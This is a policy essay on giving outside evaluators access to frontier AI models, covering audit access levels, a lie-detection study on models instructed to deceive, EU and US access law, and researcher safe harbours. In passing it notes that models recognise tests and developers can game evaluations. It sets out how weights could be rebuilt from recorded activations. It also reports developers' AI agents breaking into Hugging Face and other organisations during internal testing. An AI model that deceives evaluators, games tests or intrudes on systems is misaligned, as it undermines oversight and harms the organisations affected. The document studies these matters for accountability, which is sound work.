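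They proposed "de facto white-box" access, which would let an auditor run any computation on a model without being able to copy its weights. PySyft offers something close to this, but the auditor may run only the computations the owner approves.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, argued more modestly that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit, carries less risk than deeper access, and tests how the system actually behaves. It left open when an auditor needs more. Since then, models' ability to recognise tests has strengthened the case for deeper access, as Apollo Research (2026) argued in May.

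### What one layer of a model is worth

Cen returned to the question in November 2026 with Salil Goyal and Daniel Ho, in the study that compared deeper access with more queries and more computing power. They ran each combination of the three 64 times.

The three tasks were measuring the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, catching a developer that swaps one response for another, and detecting lies. In the second task, the developer chose its swaps carefully, using the response to the most similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. In the third, models instructed to deceive gave wrong answers to questions they otherwise got right.

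For the second and third tasks, the score is the chance that the auditor finds a random dishonest response more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | More queries | More computing power | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the gap between groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for larger auditors | Cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10 | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 |
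| Catching swapped responses | 1,500 small classifiers | Helped up to about 100 queries | Rarely helped | Raised the average score from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Added 0.17 without internal access, 0.06 with it | Added at most 0.035 with the most data | Added 0.13 for the layer nearest the output, and 0.01 or less for each further layer |

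The first result makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and a black-box auditor can already see those outputs. The second makes sense because a yes or no alone doesn't reveal the input that produced it.

The lie detection results show how well a developer can substitute more queries for deeper access. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's internals scored 0.90 on average, while an auditor with only 100 transcripts and access to a single internal layer scored 0.92. Thirty times as much data therefore did not quite make up for the missing layer on average, though it did for one of the four models, Mistral. An auditor with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

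This is encouraging for privacy technology because a program that reads one layer and returns a lie score is easy to describe in advance and reveals little about the model.

But the detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, such as when a model denies knowing something because the user has admitted to a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. Goyal and colleagues could measure this drop because their dataset labelled every lie. An auditor of a secret model, like the evaluator who searched EleutherAI's documents blind, would not know which lies the detector had missed.

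The scores also show only what these particular auditors achieved. A better method might do more with the same access.

### Research that starts without a question

All three tasks began with a precise question, so a developer could have read the code beforehand and known what it would reveal. But a lot of research begins with something odd that nobody can yet explain.

In 2023, researchers showcased GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that this is less impressive if the training data contained many such drawings. They cite a web page where people had collected TikZ drawings of ducks and other animals. If OpenAI had approved a researcher's program to search the training data for TikZ unicorns, the program might have found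 none, and the researcher might have concluded that GPT-4 had worked out the drawing by itself. A researcher free to browse the data would have been more likely to notice the drawings of other animals.

The same problem affects searches for harmful material. A researcher who can only ask whether a dataset contains a specific item can check for a particular copyrighted book, but can't find kinds of harmful content that nobody has thought to look for.

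Approval also takes time at every step. A researcher with direct access might try fifty small experiments in a day, each based on the previous result. If the company took one working day to approve each experiment, the same work would take ten weeks.

Faster approval would help. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, published in 2023, allowed for approval by "an automatic process" as well as a manual one. Automatic approval would remove most of the ten weeks, if companies were willing to use it for more than simple statistics.

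Another solution is to let researchers explore first and have staff review their work at the end. OpenMined describes how the US government does this in its Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. A researcher with special sworn status enters the building without electronic devices, analyses sensitive data on a secure computer, submits the code and goes home without results. Staff then review the project and send the results if it passes. Like embedding, this depends on trusting the researcher with what they see.

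Advance approval therefore works well for studies that test a known concern, but poorly for research that looks for unknown ones. A developer that lets researchers run only pre-approved code has answered the privacy objection for studies of known concerns, but it shouldn't claim to have opened its model to the search for new ones.

### When the evaluator has secrets too

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne published their paper in March 2025, a month after Beers and Toner's article. They use sets to describe what each side wants. Call everything the model's owner knows I_M and everything the evaluator knows I_E. Then:

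- P_M is the part of I_M that the owner wants to keep private, such as the weights.
- R_E is the part of I_M that the evaluator needs, such as which version of the model is being tested.
- P_E is the part of I_E that the evaluator wants to keep private, such as the test questions.
- R_M is the part of I_E that the owner needs, such as assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits.

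A privacy problem exists if P_M overlaps with R_E or P_E overlaps with R_M. If both pairs overlap, the privacy problem is mutual.

The second overlap arises because the model's owner wants to check that the evaluator is not misusing the model. The simplest way to check is to watch the test, but this also reveals the test questions, which the owner does not need.

An evaluator has good reason to worry that a developer will tune its system to the one figure the evaluator plans to report. Suppose a test of a safety filter contains 100 dangerous prompts and 900 harmless ones, and the filter catches 70 of the dangerous ones. Its true positive rate, the share of dangerous prompts it catches, is 70%. If the developer knows the evaluator will report only that rate, it can retrain the filter to block nearly everything. The new filter might score 99% but also block 800 harmless prompts, which would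 make it useless to customers. The developer could then bring back the old filter after the test.

Volkswagen did something similar. Software in its cars used the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other signs to recognise an official emissions test, and controlled emissions properly only during the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne note that an AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

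Some evaluators have already changed their tests to reduce this risk. ARC-AGI's creators tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions from the reasoning benchmark and kept their fully private set away from the company's API. Some developers promise certain customers not to store their inputs, but an evaluator has no obvious way to check this.

### Why most proposals protect the developer

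*Ensuring mutual privacy* finds that nearly all the main proposals for secure access protect only the developer. OpenMined's 2023 design required the model's owner to read and approve all the audit code. Two proposals for audits with zero-knowledge proofs assumed that the owner could see the whole audit. Casper and colleagues suggested research APIs, secure rooms at the developer's offices and confidentiality contracts, all of which keep the model on the developer's servers and let the developer watch the research. The GPT-2 trial went further by hiding the questions from the model's owner, though not the code.

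This is not surprising, because the proposals responded to developers' objections, and evaluators had little power to raise their own. Evaluations were voluntary, so a developer that disliked an evaluator's terms could refuse them without penalty. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne also warn of the opposite danger, that a badly written law could force developers to give access in ways that put their models at risk.

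Their criticism is now partly out of date, because in the Gemini pilot Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. But that pilot used fixed sets of questions, and an evaluator who wants to keep a new method secret, rather than a list of prompts, needs to hide code. Beers and Toner reported in February 2025 that OpenMined was working on this, so that researchers could do more sophisticated work "without as much oversight by model owners". They also saw a commercial benefit, since a private auditing firm could treat its test prompts as its own intellectual property.

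One argument for letting the developer watch is that developers often know best how to get the most out of their own models. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the auditors' methods. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne reply that a developer can provide most of this help by giving evaluators more information about the model (I_M), without receiving I_E in return, and that some wasted effort is acceptable for the sake of independence.

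### Could hidden code steal the model?

The more serious objection is that code the developer cannot read might copy the model. Casper and colleagues warn that sharing certain records of a model's internal activity could let someone reconstruct its weights without reading them directly, though they think sharing a few weights is probably harmless.

To see how, consider one layer that multiplies a list of 10,000 numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, W, to produce another list of 10,000 numbers, *y*:

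*y* = W*x*

Every token the model processes provides one pair of *x* and *y*. Someone who collects 10,000 pairs, with no *x* that is just a combination of the others, can put them side by side in two tables, X and Y, and solve for the weights:

W = YX⁻¹

Ten conversations of 1,000 tokens each could supply enough pairs to work out all 100 million weights in that layer. A study that recorded both lists would look like ordinary research on the model's internal activity, and the researcher might not realise how much the recordings revealed.

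Automatic checks on what leaves the enclave can prevent this without anyone reading the code. If the rules allow only percentages rounded to whole numbers, each result has 101 possible values and so carries less than 7 bits of information, whatever the hidden code does. A thousand results carry less than 7,000 bits, or about 875 bytes. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each is more than a billion times as large. Without rounding, a malicious program could hide stolen numbers in the later decimal places of an innocent-looking score.

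But 875 bytes can hold a paragraph of text, which could be enough to describe the model's architecture. To protect secrets that small, the developer also has to restrict what the evaluator's hidden code can read. The Gemini pilot's rule for Google's hidden code could also apply to the evaluator's. The code could call only functions from an agreed list, such as those for sending a prompt and returning the answer, and the list would include none that open the model's files.

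Checks of this kind work well for a benchmark, but they would severely limit a study of internal activity, because the researcher often wants to see the recordings themselves. Some automatic checks could be less strict. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne suggest that software might detect the systematic pattern of queries needed to extract a model, although they describe this as hypothetical. For now, a developer can reasonably insist that a person reads the code before detailed recordings leave its servers. That person could work for a third party both sides trust, so that the developer would not learn the evaluator's methods.

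### Refusing a question

In *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, its entry in the UK government's catalogue, OpenMined warns that if a study needs something a company's own API doesn't support, the company can refuse by citing the cost of adding it. PySyft removes that excuse, but the company keeps its veto, as Beers and Toner acknowledge.

Approval is a technical safeguard if a company reads researchers' code only to check that it reveals nothing beyond the answer to their question. If the company still refuses to run code that has passed this check, it is deciding that outsiders shouldn't know the answer. That is a choice about how much scrutiny to accept, and the company can no longer defend it as data protection.

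Letting a company choose which studies to approve can mislead the public even if every published study is honest. Suppose researchers propose ten studies, and the company approves the seven it expects to do well in. Readers who see seven good results and don't know about the other three will think too highly of the company. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have full editorial control, but this wouldn't help, because the rejected studies would have no results to publish.

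Developers already choose most of the questions. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Developers had carried out 68% of these evaluations internally. The same few outside groups appeared repeatedly, and some received money from the developers they helped to evaluate. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, attributes companies' reluctance to support outside testing to "fear of exposing flaws in their products". It proposes a safe harbour that would protect good-faith researchers from punishment but would not oblige companies to answer their questions.

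It would be fair to refuse a study that might reveal personal details or model weights in a way no available check could prevent, or whose answer might itself be instructions for making a weapon. Staff time is also a legitimate concern, since someone who understands both the code and the model has to read every new program.

Computing costs vary widely between studies. If a study needs 200 million tokens of output and the company charges customers $10 per million, the study uses $2,000 worth of the product. Few frontier developers could plausibly refuse over that amount. Retraining a large model for a researcher costs much more, because it ties up many processors and usually needs the company's engineers. Casper and colleagues note that developers may spend weeks or months finding the right settings for this kind of training.

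A study takes the same resources whether or not its findings will flatter the company, so outsiders can test a company's claim that it lacks the staff to help. If the claim is true, the company should be turning down convenient studies as well as awkward ones, and it should change its mind if the researcher offers to pay. It could avoid suspicion by setting aside a fixed number of staff hours and processor hours each year and letting an independent panel award them.

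The possibility of a misleading study is a weaker reason. The company may be right that a researcher has misunderstood its model, but it can say so when the study comes out. Fear of embarrassment or lawsuits is understandable, but if it were a good enough reason, a company could block the studies the public most needs.

In all these cases the company decides whether its own excuse is valid. Casper and colleagues suggested a process in which a developer could object to a particular request and have someone else decide. They proposed this for requests that might expose the model, but it would work for any refusal. A public list of refused studies, with the reason for each, would be an easy first step. OpenAI has already agreed to something similar: Transluce will report which of its requests the company declined.

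### What companies do with the findings

After several AI companies had promised to let evaluators in, the Washington think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026), an article about how to make sure the results of that access are useful. An evaluator with full access could still learn little if the company had made no claim definite enough to test.

Cotra gave an example the same month. Companies publish their models' scores on tests of alignment, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or taught them to do well on those tests. Full access to the scores would not settle this, so an evaluator would have to invent a new test that the company had not trained for. That is much harder if the company must first read and approve the test.

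Good evidence may also fail to change what companies do. In November the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined whether companies act on what outside evaluators find. Stephen Casper, who was first author on the 2024 paper on black-box access, and three colleagues reviewed 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation groups had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. By the standards of the companies' own safety frameworks, 211 of these described a possible safety hazard in an identifiable company's model.

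The team judged 179 of the findings to be significant risks. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model that the company linked to the finding. The team found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% probably overstates the share of findings that companies neglected, because a company that fixed a fault quietly, or announced a fix without saying who had found the problem, would count as not having responded. Companies sometimes have good reason to keep quiet, since describing a fix can show attackers where to look. Nobody outside the companies can say how much lower the true share is.

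Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, medicines, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI needs formal procedures for companies to respond to findings, fix the problems and have the fixes checked. Such procedures would expose far fewer secrets than white-box access does. A company could tell an evaluator that it had fixed a reported fault, and invite another test, without revealing its weights, its users' conversations or its training methods.

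## What the law accepts as a reason to refuse

Nearly all the access described so far depends on a company's consent. A company that is free to refuse does not have to prove that its secrets are at risk, so its reasons matter legally only where a law gives someone the right to demand access. European Union law lets approved researchers demand data from the largest online platforms and lets the European Commission demand access to AI models. In both cases, secrecy usually affects how the company must give access, not whether it must. Outside researchers in the United States have almost no right to demand access, so the argument there is mostly about whether a company may punish people who study its products without permission.

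### How researchers can demand a platform's data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 40 opens two routes to their data. One is for information that anyone can already see, such as public posts. The other is for information that only the company holds, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how it works:

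1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, either at home or in the country where the platform has its EU base. The project must concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as a threat to elections or public health, or the platform's efforts to reduce one. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), published by the Irish regulator, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe. They must also explain why they need the data and promise to publish their results free of charge.
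2. The regulator in the platform's home country has 80 working days to decide. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which fixes the date and the manner of access.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, it can do so on only two grounds. Either it does not have the data, or giving access would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose at least one other way to provide access.
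4. The regulator has 15 days to rule on the objection. When a platform cites security or trade secrets, the regulator considers how well it has supported the claim, how likely and how serious the harm would be, and how far the planned safeguards already prevent it.
5. A platform that disagrees has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The regulator can decline to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails. The platform can also go to court.

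If every step up to the end of mediation took as long as the rules allow, the researcher would wait about 33 weeks. The regulator can extend the first stage, and a court case would add more time.

The Commission explains in the regulation's preamble that "commercial considerations should not be considered as a ground to automatically refuse access". They are a reason to change the means of access, for example by adding security requirements. Beers and Toner made a similar argument about AI developers. A preamble only guides how courts read the binding articles, and the word "automatically" leaves some room to refuse in an extreme case. But a platform that objects has to explain the danger and suggest a remedy, which is much more than AI developers usually have to do.

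Users' privacy is not a separate ground for objecting. The regulator deals with it beforehand by checking the applicants' safeguards and choosing a suitable form of access. The preamble confirms that Article 40 creates a legal obligation to share the data. This gives the platform a lawful basis for sharing personal data under EU data protection law, so it can't refuse an approved request for lack of one.

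The regulator can have the data sent to the researchers or require them to work in a secure environment that the data never leaves. That environment must log who uses it and have enough computing power for the project. The platform can't restrict the researchers' software unless the request allows it. Researchers can ask for sensitive material, including the data behind personalised recommendations and the results of experiments on unreleased features.

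The procedure also addresses a company's power to choose what researchers study. The regulator approves each study and publishes a summary of every request it sends to a platform. A platform can suggest how to provide access, but its suggestions do not bind the regulator.

### Few requests and one fine

The Irish regulator oversees 15 of the 25 services that the Commission had designated by autumn 2025. It surveyed prospective applicants that September, and 103 of them expected to make a total of 602 requests in the first year, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The application portal opened on 28 October. By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months later, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, the European Commission reports. At the predicted rate, they would have received more than 300.

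In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), a team describes applying for TikTok's data on the day the portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot that discussed how Article 40 should work. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February for failing five of seven criteria. Among other things, the regulator found that the team had not sufficiently shown that it was independent of commercial interests or could keep the data secure. The application failed before TikTok had to raise any objection about trade secrets.

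*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) also reports legal, technical and organisational barriers. In 2026 a law firm writing on Mondaq still expected the Irish regulator to issue its first reasoned request soon. The firm added that a platform that thinks it need not give a researcher any data may have to appeal against the request under Irish law, because the amendment procedure is only for changing a request. So there is little evidence yet of how strictly regulators will judge a claim that data is too secret to share.

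The Commission has been tougher about public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in its first decision against a platform for breaking the DSA. The fine covered three breaches, and Eunews reports that €40 million was for obstructing researchers. Pingen explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X's terms of service banned researchers from collecting public information automatically, and that its procedure for requesting access created further obstacles. X had 90 working days to fix this, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

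The fine shows that blocking researchers can be expensive. But the information X restricted access to was already public, so the case did not test whether protecting a real trade secret would have been a valid defence.

### Which AI services the DSA covers

The DSA applies to services with many users, regardless of how advanced or dangerous the underlying model is. Bruns (2026), in notes on a September conference talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that the Commission recently designated ChatGPT as a search engine, because it can search the web and the DSA has no category for very large AI services.

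A newly designated service has four months before the strictest duties apply, so Article 40 should cover ChatGPT by mid-January 2027 at the latest. A vetted researcher could then propose a study like Trask's of whether an AI system harms its users' mental health. A request might not cover conversations in which ChatGPT did not search for anything, because OpenAI could argue that those are not part of the search engine.

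Article 40 may also cover chatbots built into other designated services, since platforms have to assess the risks of their own features. It would not cover a separate chatbot with fewer than 45 million EU users. It is also not well suited to requests for model weights or checkpoints. It provides for access to data about a service and its risks, and researchers would have to persuade a regulator that a trained model counts as such data.

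### The Commission's power over models

The EU's AI Act deals with models more directly, but researchers can't invoke it themselves. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether a company is obeying the act when its written answers are not enough to show this. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and fine a company that refuses them access. It has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

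Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask a company for a model's weights and source code, and for access to the computers that run the model. Evaluators may inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, and may get every level of access that the company's employees have. The company can't impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

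The Commission can also make the company turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This would solve much of the problem Bucknall, Trager and Osborne described, in which a company learns an evaluator's methods by watching the test.

Neither Article 92 nor the rules on access let a company refuse because the material is secret. But the Commission may request only the access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, so a company could argue that testing the model's answers does not require access to its weights. European courts already weigh such arguments. In a 2024 German competition case, the Federal Supreme Court asked whether disclosing trade secrets was "suitable, necessary, and appropriate", according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

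The act protects secrets mainly by placing duties on the people who receive them. Article 78, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, requires officials and others who apply the act to protect intellectual property, trade secrets and source code. Margoni and King (2026) point out that this protection is subject to the exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

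Experts the Commission appoints must promise confidentiality and have adequate security. The company may object that an expert is not independent or competent, but it has no veto. When judging independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research know frontier developers well because they work with them. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but a company under investigation could use it to challenge the people best able to understand its systems.

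Other rules let a company's outside lawyers and technical experts read the unredacted evidence against it, which may contain other companies' secrets. The Commission limits the number of readers, knows their names in advance and can make them read some documents on its premises. Readers must report any job they take over the next three years with the accused company or a competitor. In exceptional cases, the Commission can still withhold a document if the likely harm outweighs the company's need to see it. In its request to Anthropic, a UK parliamentary committee made the same distinction between reading evidence and publishing it.

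An academic who wants to study a frontier model can't open a Commission investigation. The Commission chooses whom to investigate, and it may not have enough staff to do so often. When the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter finished it in 2025, they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

### When a developer may do without outside evaluators

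The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. A developer that has not signed must still obey the act, but can choose another way to show that it does.

The code's chapter on the most advanced models (online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) commits developers to having independent outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk. Neither of the two exceptions mentions privacy, security or trade secrets.

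The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that either passed a full assessment or was on the market before the code appeared. The developer must expect no materially different danger from the new model. Its benchmark scores must be no higher than the older model's, within a negligible margin of error, and there must be no other known reason to think it riskier. A clearly more capable model should therefore not qualify.

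A series of small improvements could be harder to judge, because developers may ignore minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. If each new model counts as similar to the last and then becomes the basis for the next comparison, a company's models might improve a great deal without an outside evaluation. The company is supposed to allow a wide margin for uncertainty, but it makes the comparison itself.

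The second exception is for a developer that can't find qualified evaluators. It must have looked early, for example by keeping a public call open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. Security can be a reason to refuse under this exception, because qualified evaluators must have proper information security and agree to protect any confidential information they have to see. A university group with weak security could fail to qualify even if it had the best method.

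The evaluators should get whatever access the test requires, which can include the model's internal activity, word probabilities and written reasoning. The developer has to consider the risk to the model's security, but under the code it should address that risk by adding security measures.

Developers also commit to giving an adequate number of outside evaluators free access after a model's release. This covers the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the written reasoning of both where it exists. Models that are similarly safe or safer are exempt from this too. Companies choose the evaluators but must publish suitable selection criteria. They can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This power to delay is much narrower than the right Anthropic kept in its agreement with METR to remove any non-public information,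 although the code also expects evaluators to protect confidential material.

Models released before August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The first investigations

The Commission may soon show how it will use its powers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. The investigations would concern the break-ins by the companies' AI agents at Hugging Face and three other organisations.

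In October, the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. If it finds the answers inadequate, it could demand access to the models under Article 92.

The companies may have a defence unrelated to secrecy, because the AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened during internal testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but that lawyers have contested whether the act reaches that far. If the companies win this argument, the Commission might struggle to get access to models that a developer uses only internally, which are the models that supporters of embedded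 evaluators most want outsiders to examine.

### Sharing a trade secret without losing it

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. A developer can normally show its training methods to an evaluator without losing this protection if the evaluator has agreed to keep them confidential. Companies routinely share secrets with employees, suppliers and possible buyers on those terms.

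In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered pesticide safety data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency. The court held that trade secrets are a form of property, and that an owner loses this property by disclosing the secret to people who have no duty to protect it. It also held that the government might owe compensation if it revealed data it had promised to keep confidential, but not if a company had submitted the data in return for permission to sell its product, knowing that the law allowed disclosure.

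A US law that made confidential inspection a condition of selling a frontier model would therefore have some precedent, but one that made companies publish their methods would be riskier. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report their ingredients to the state, which could publish them.

The requirement for reasonable measures gives developers a good reason to insist on contracts, vetting and secure rooms. It also justifies withholding a secret from a researcher who will not promise to keep it, but it is not a legal reason to refuse a researcher who accepts those terms. The developer can still fear a leak, because a court can award damages but can't make the information secret again.

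### American bills and state laws

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have given American researchers a right similar to Article 40. A bipartisan group of senators led by Chris Coons introduced it in 2022 and again in 2023, but it never became law. The National Science Foundation would have reviewed research proposals, and platforms would have had to supply data under privacy and security rules for the ones it approved. The bill would also have protected researchers who collected public information responsibly. Its sponsors wrote it for social media, so it would probably not have covered a standalone chatbot.

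In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make developers of advanced AI give the Department of Energy the materials it needs to test a model, including weights and training data if the department asks for them. Like the EU's AI Act, it would compel access for the government but not for independent academics.

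In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, has no such requirement. Large developers must publish a safety framework and disclose how much they used outside evaluators, so a company that used none can comply by saying so.

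SB 53 lets a developer redact its mandatory disclosures to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar transparency-based approach. The developers that signed the White House Accord promised to work with outside auditors, but that promise does not give researchers a legal right of access.

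### Protecting people who were not invited

Many useful studies need only the public version of a model. The researchers who run them want only to know that the company will not close their accounts or sue them.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for that work. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or that researchers who lost their accounts could have a fair and open way to appeal.

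Existing law only partly protects outside researchers. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That does not stop a company from suing, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for researchers who get around AI models' safeguards, partly because the obstacles researchers described came from companies' terms and account bans. An exemption would not remove those obstacles, but a promise from the companies would.

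Several developers already had policies to protect people who reported ordinary security holes. The most important extension of that protection since then is in the EU's Code of Practice. Its signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promise no legal or technical retaliation against independent outside evaluators for testing models or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, endanger the public, misuse confidential user data or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws.

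This promise covers both halves of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, but it may not cover everyone they had in mind. It appears in a passage about evaluators the company has selected, so a student with an ordinary account may not be able to rely on it. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that developers can adopt. A company willing to make that kind of promise can cover researchers whom nobody has selected.

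Privacy and intellectual property are weak reasons to refuse researchers a safe harbour, because it gives them no data or internal access that ordinary customers lack. Misuse is a more serious concern, since a criminal whose account the company has closed could claim to be a researcher. Approving researchers in advance would make such claims easier to check, and the company could still ban anyone who broke the conditions.

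But a safe harbour can't replace a right of access. A safe harbour would let a researcher safely show that a chatbot sometimes encourages people to harm themselves. To find out how many users had received such answers, the researcher would need the company's logs, which the company could still refuse to share unless a law like Article 40 applied.
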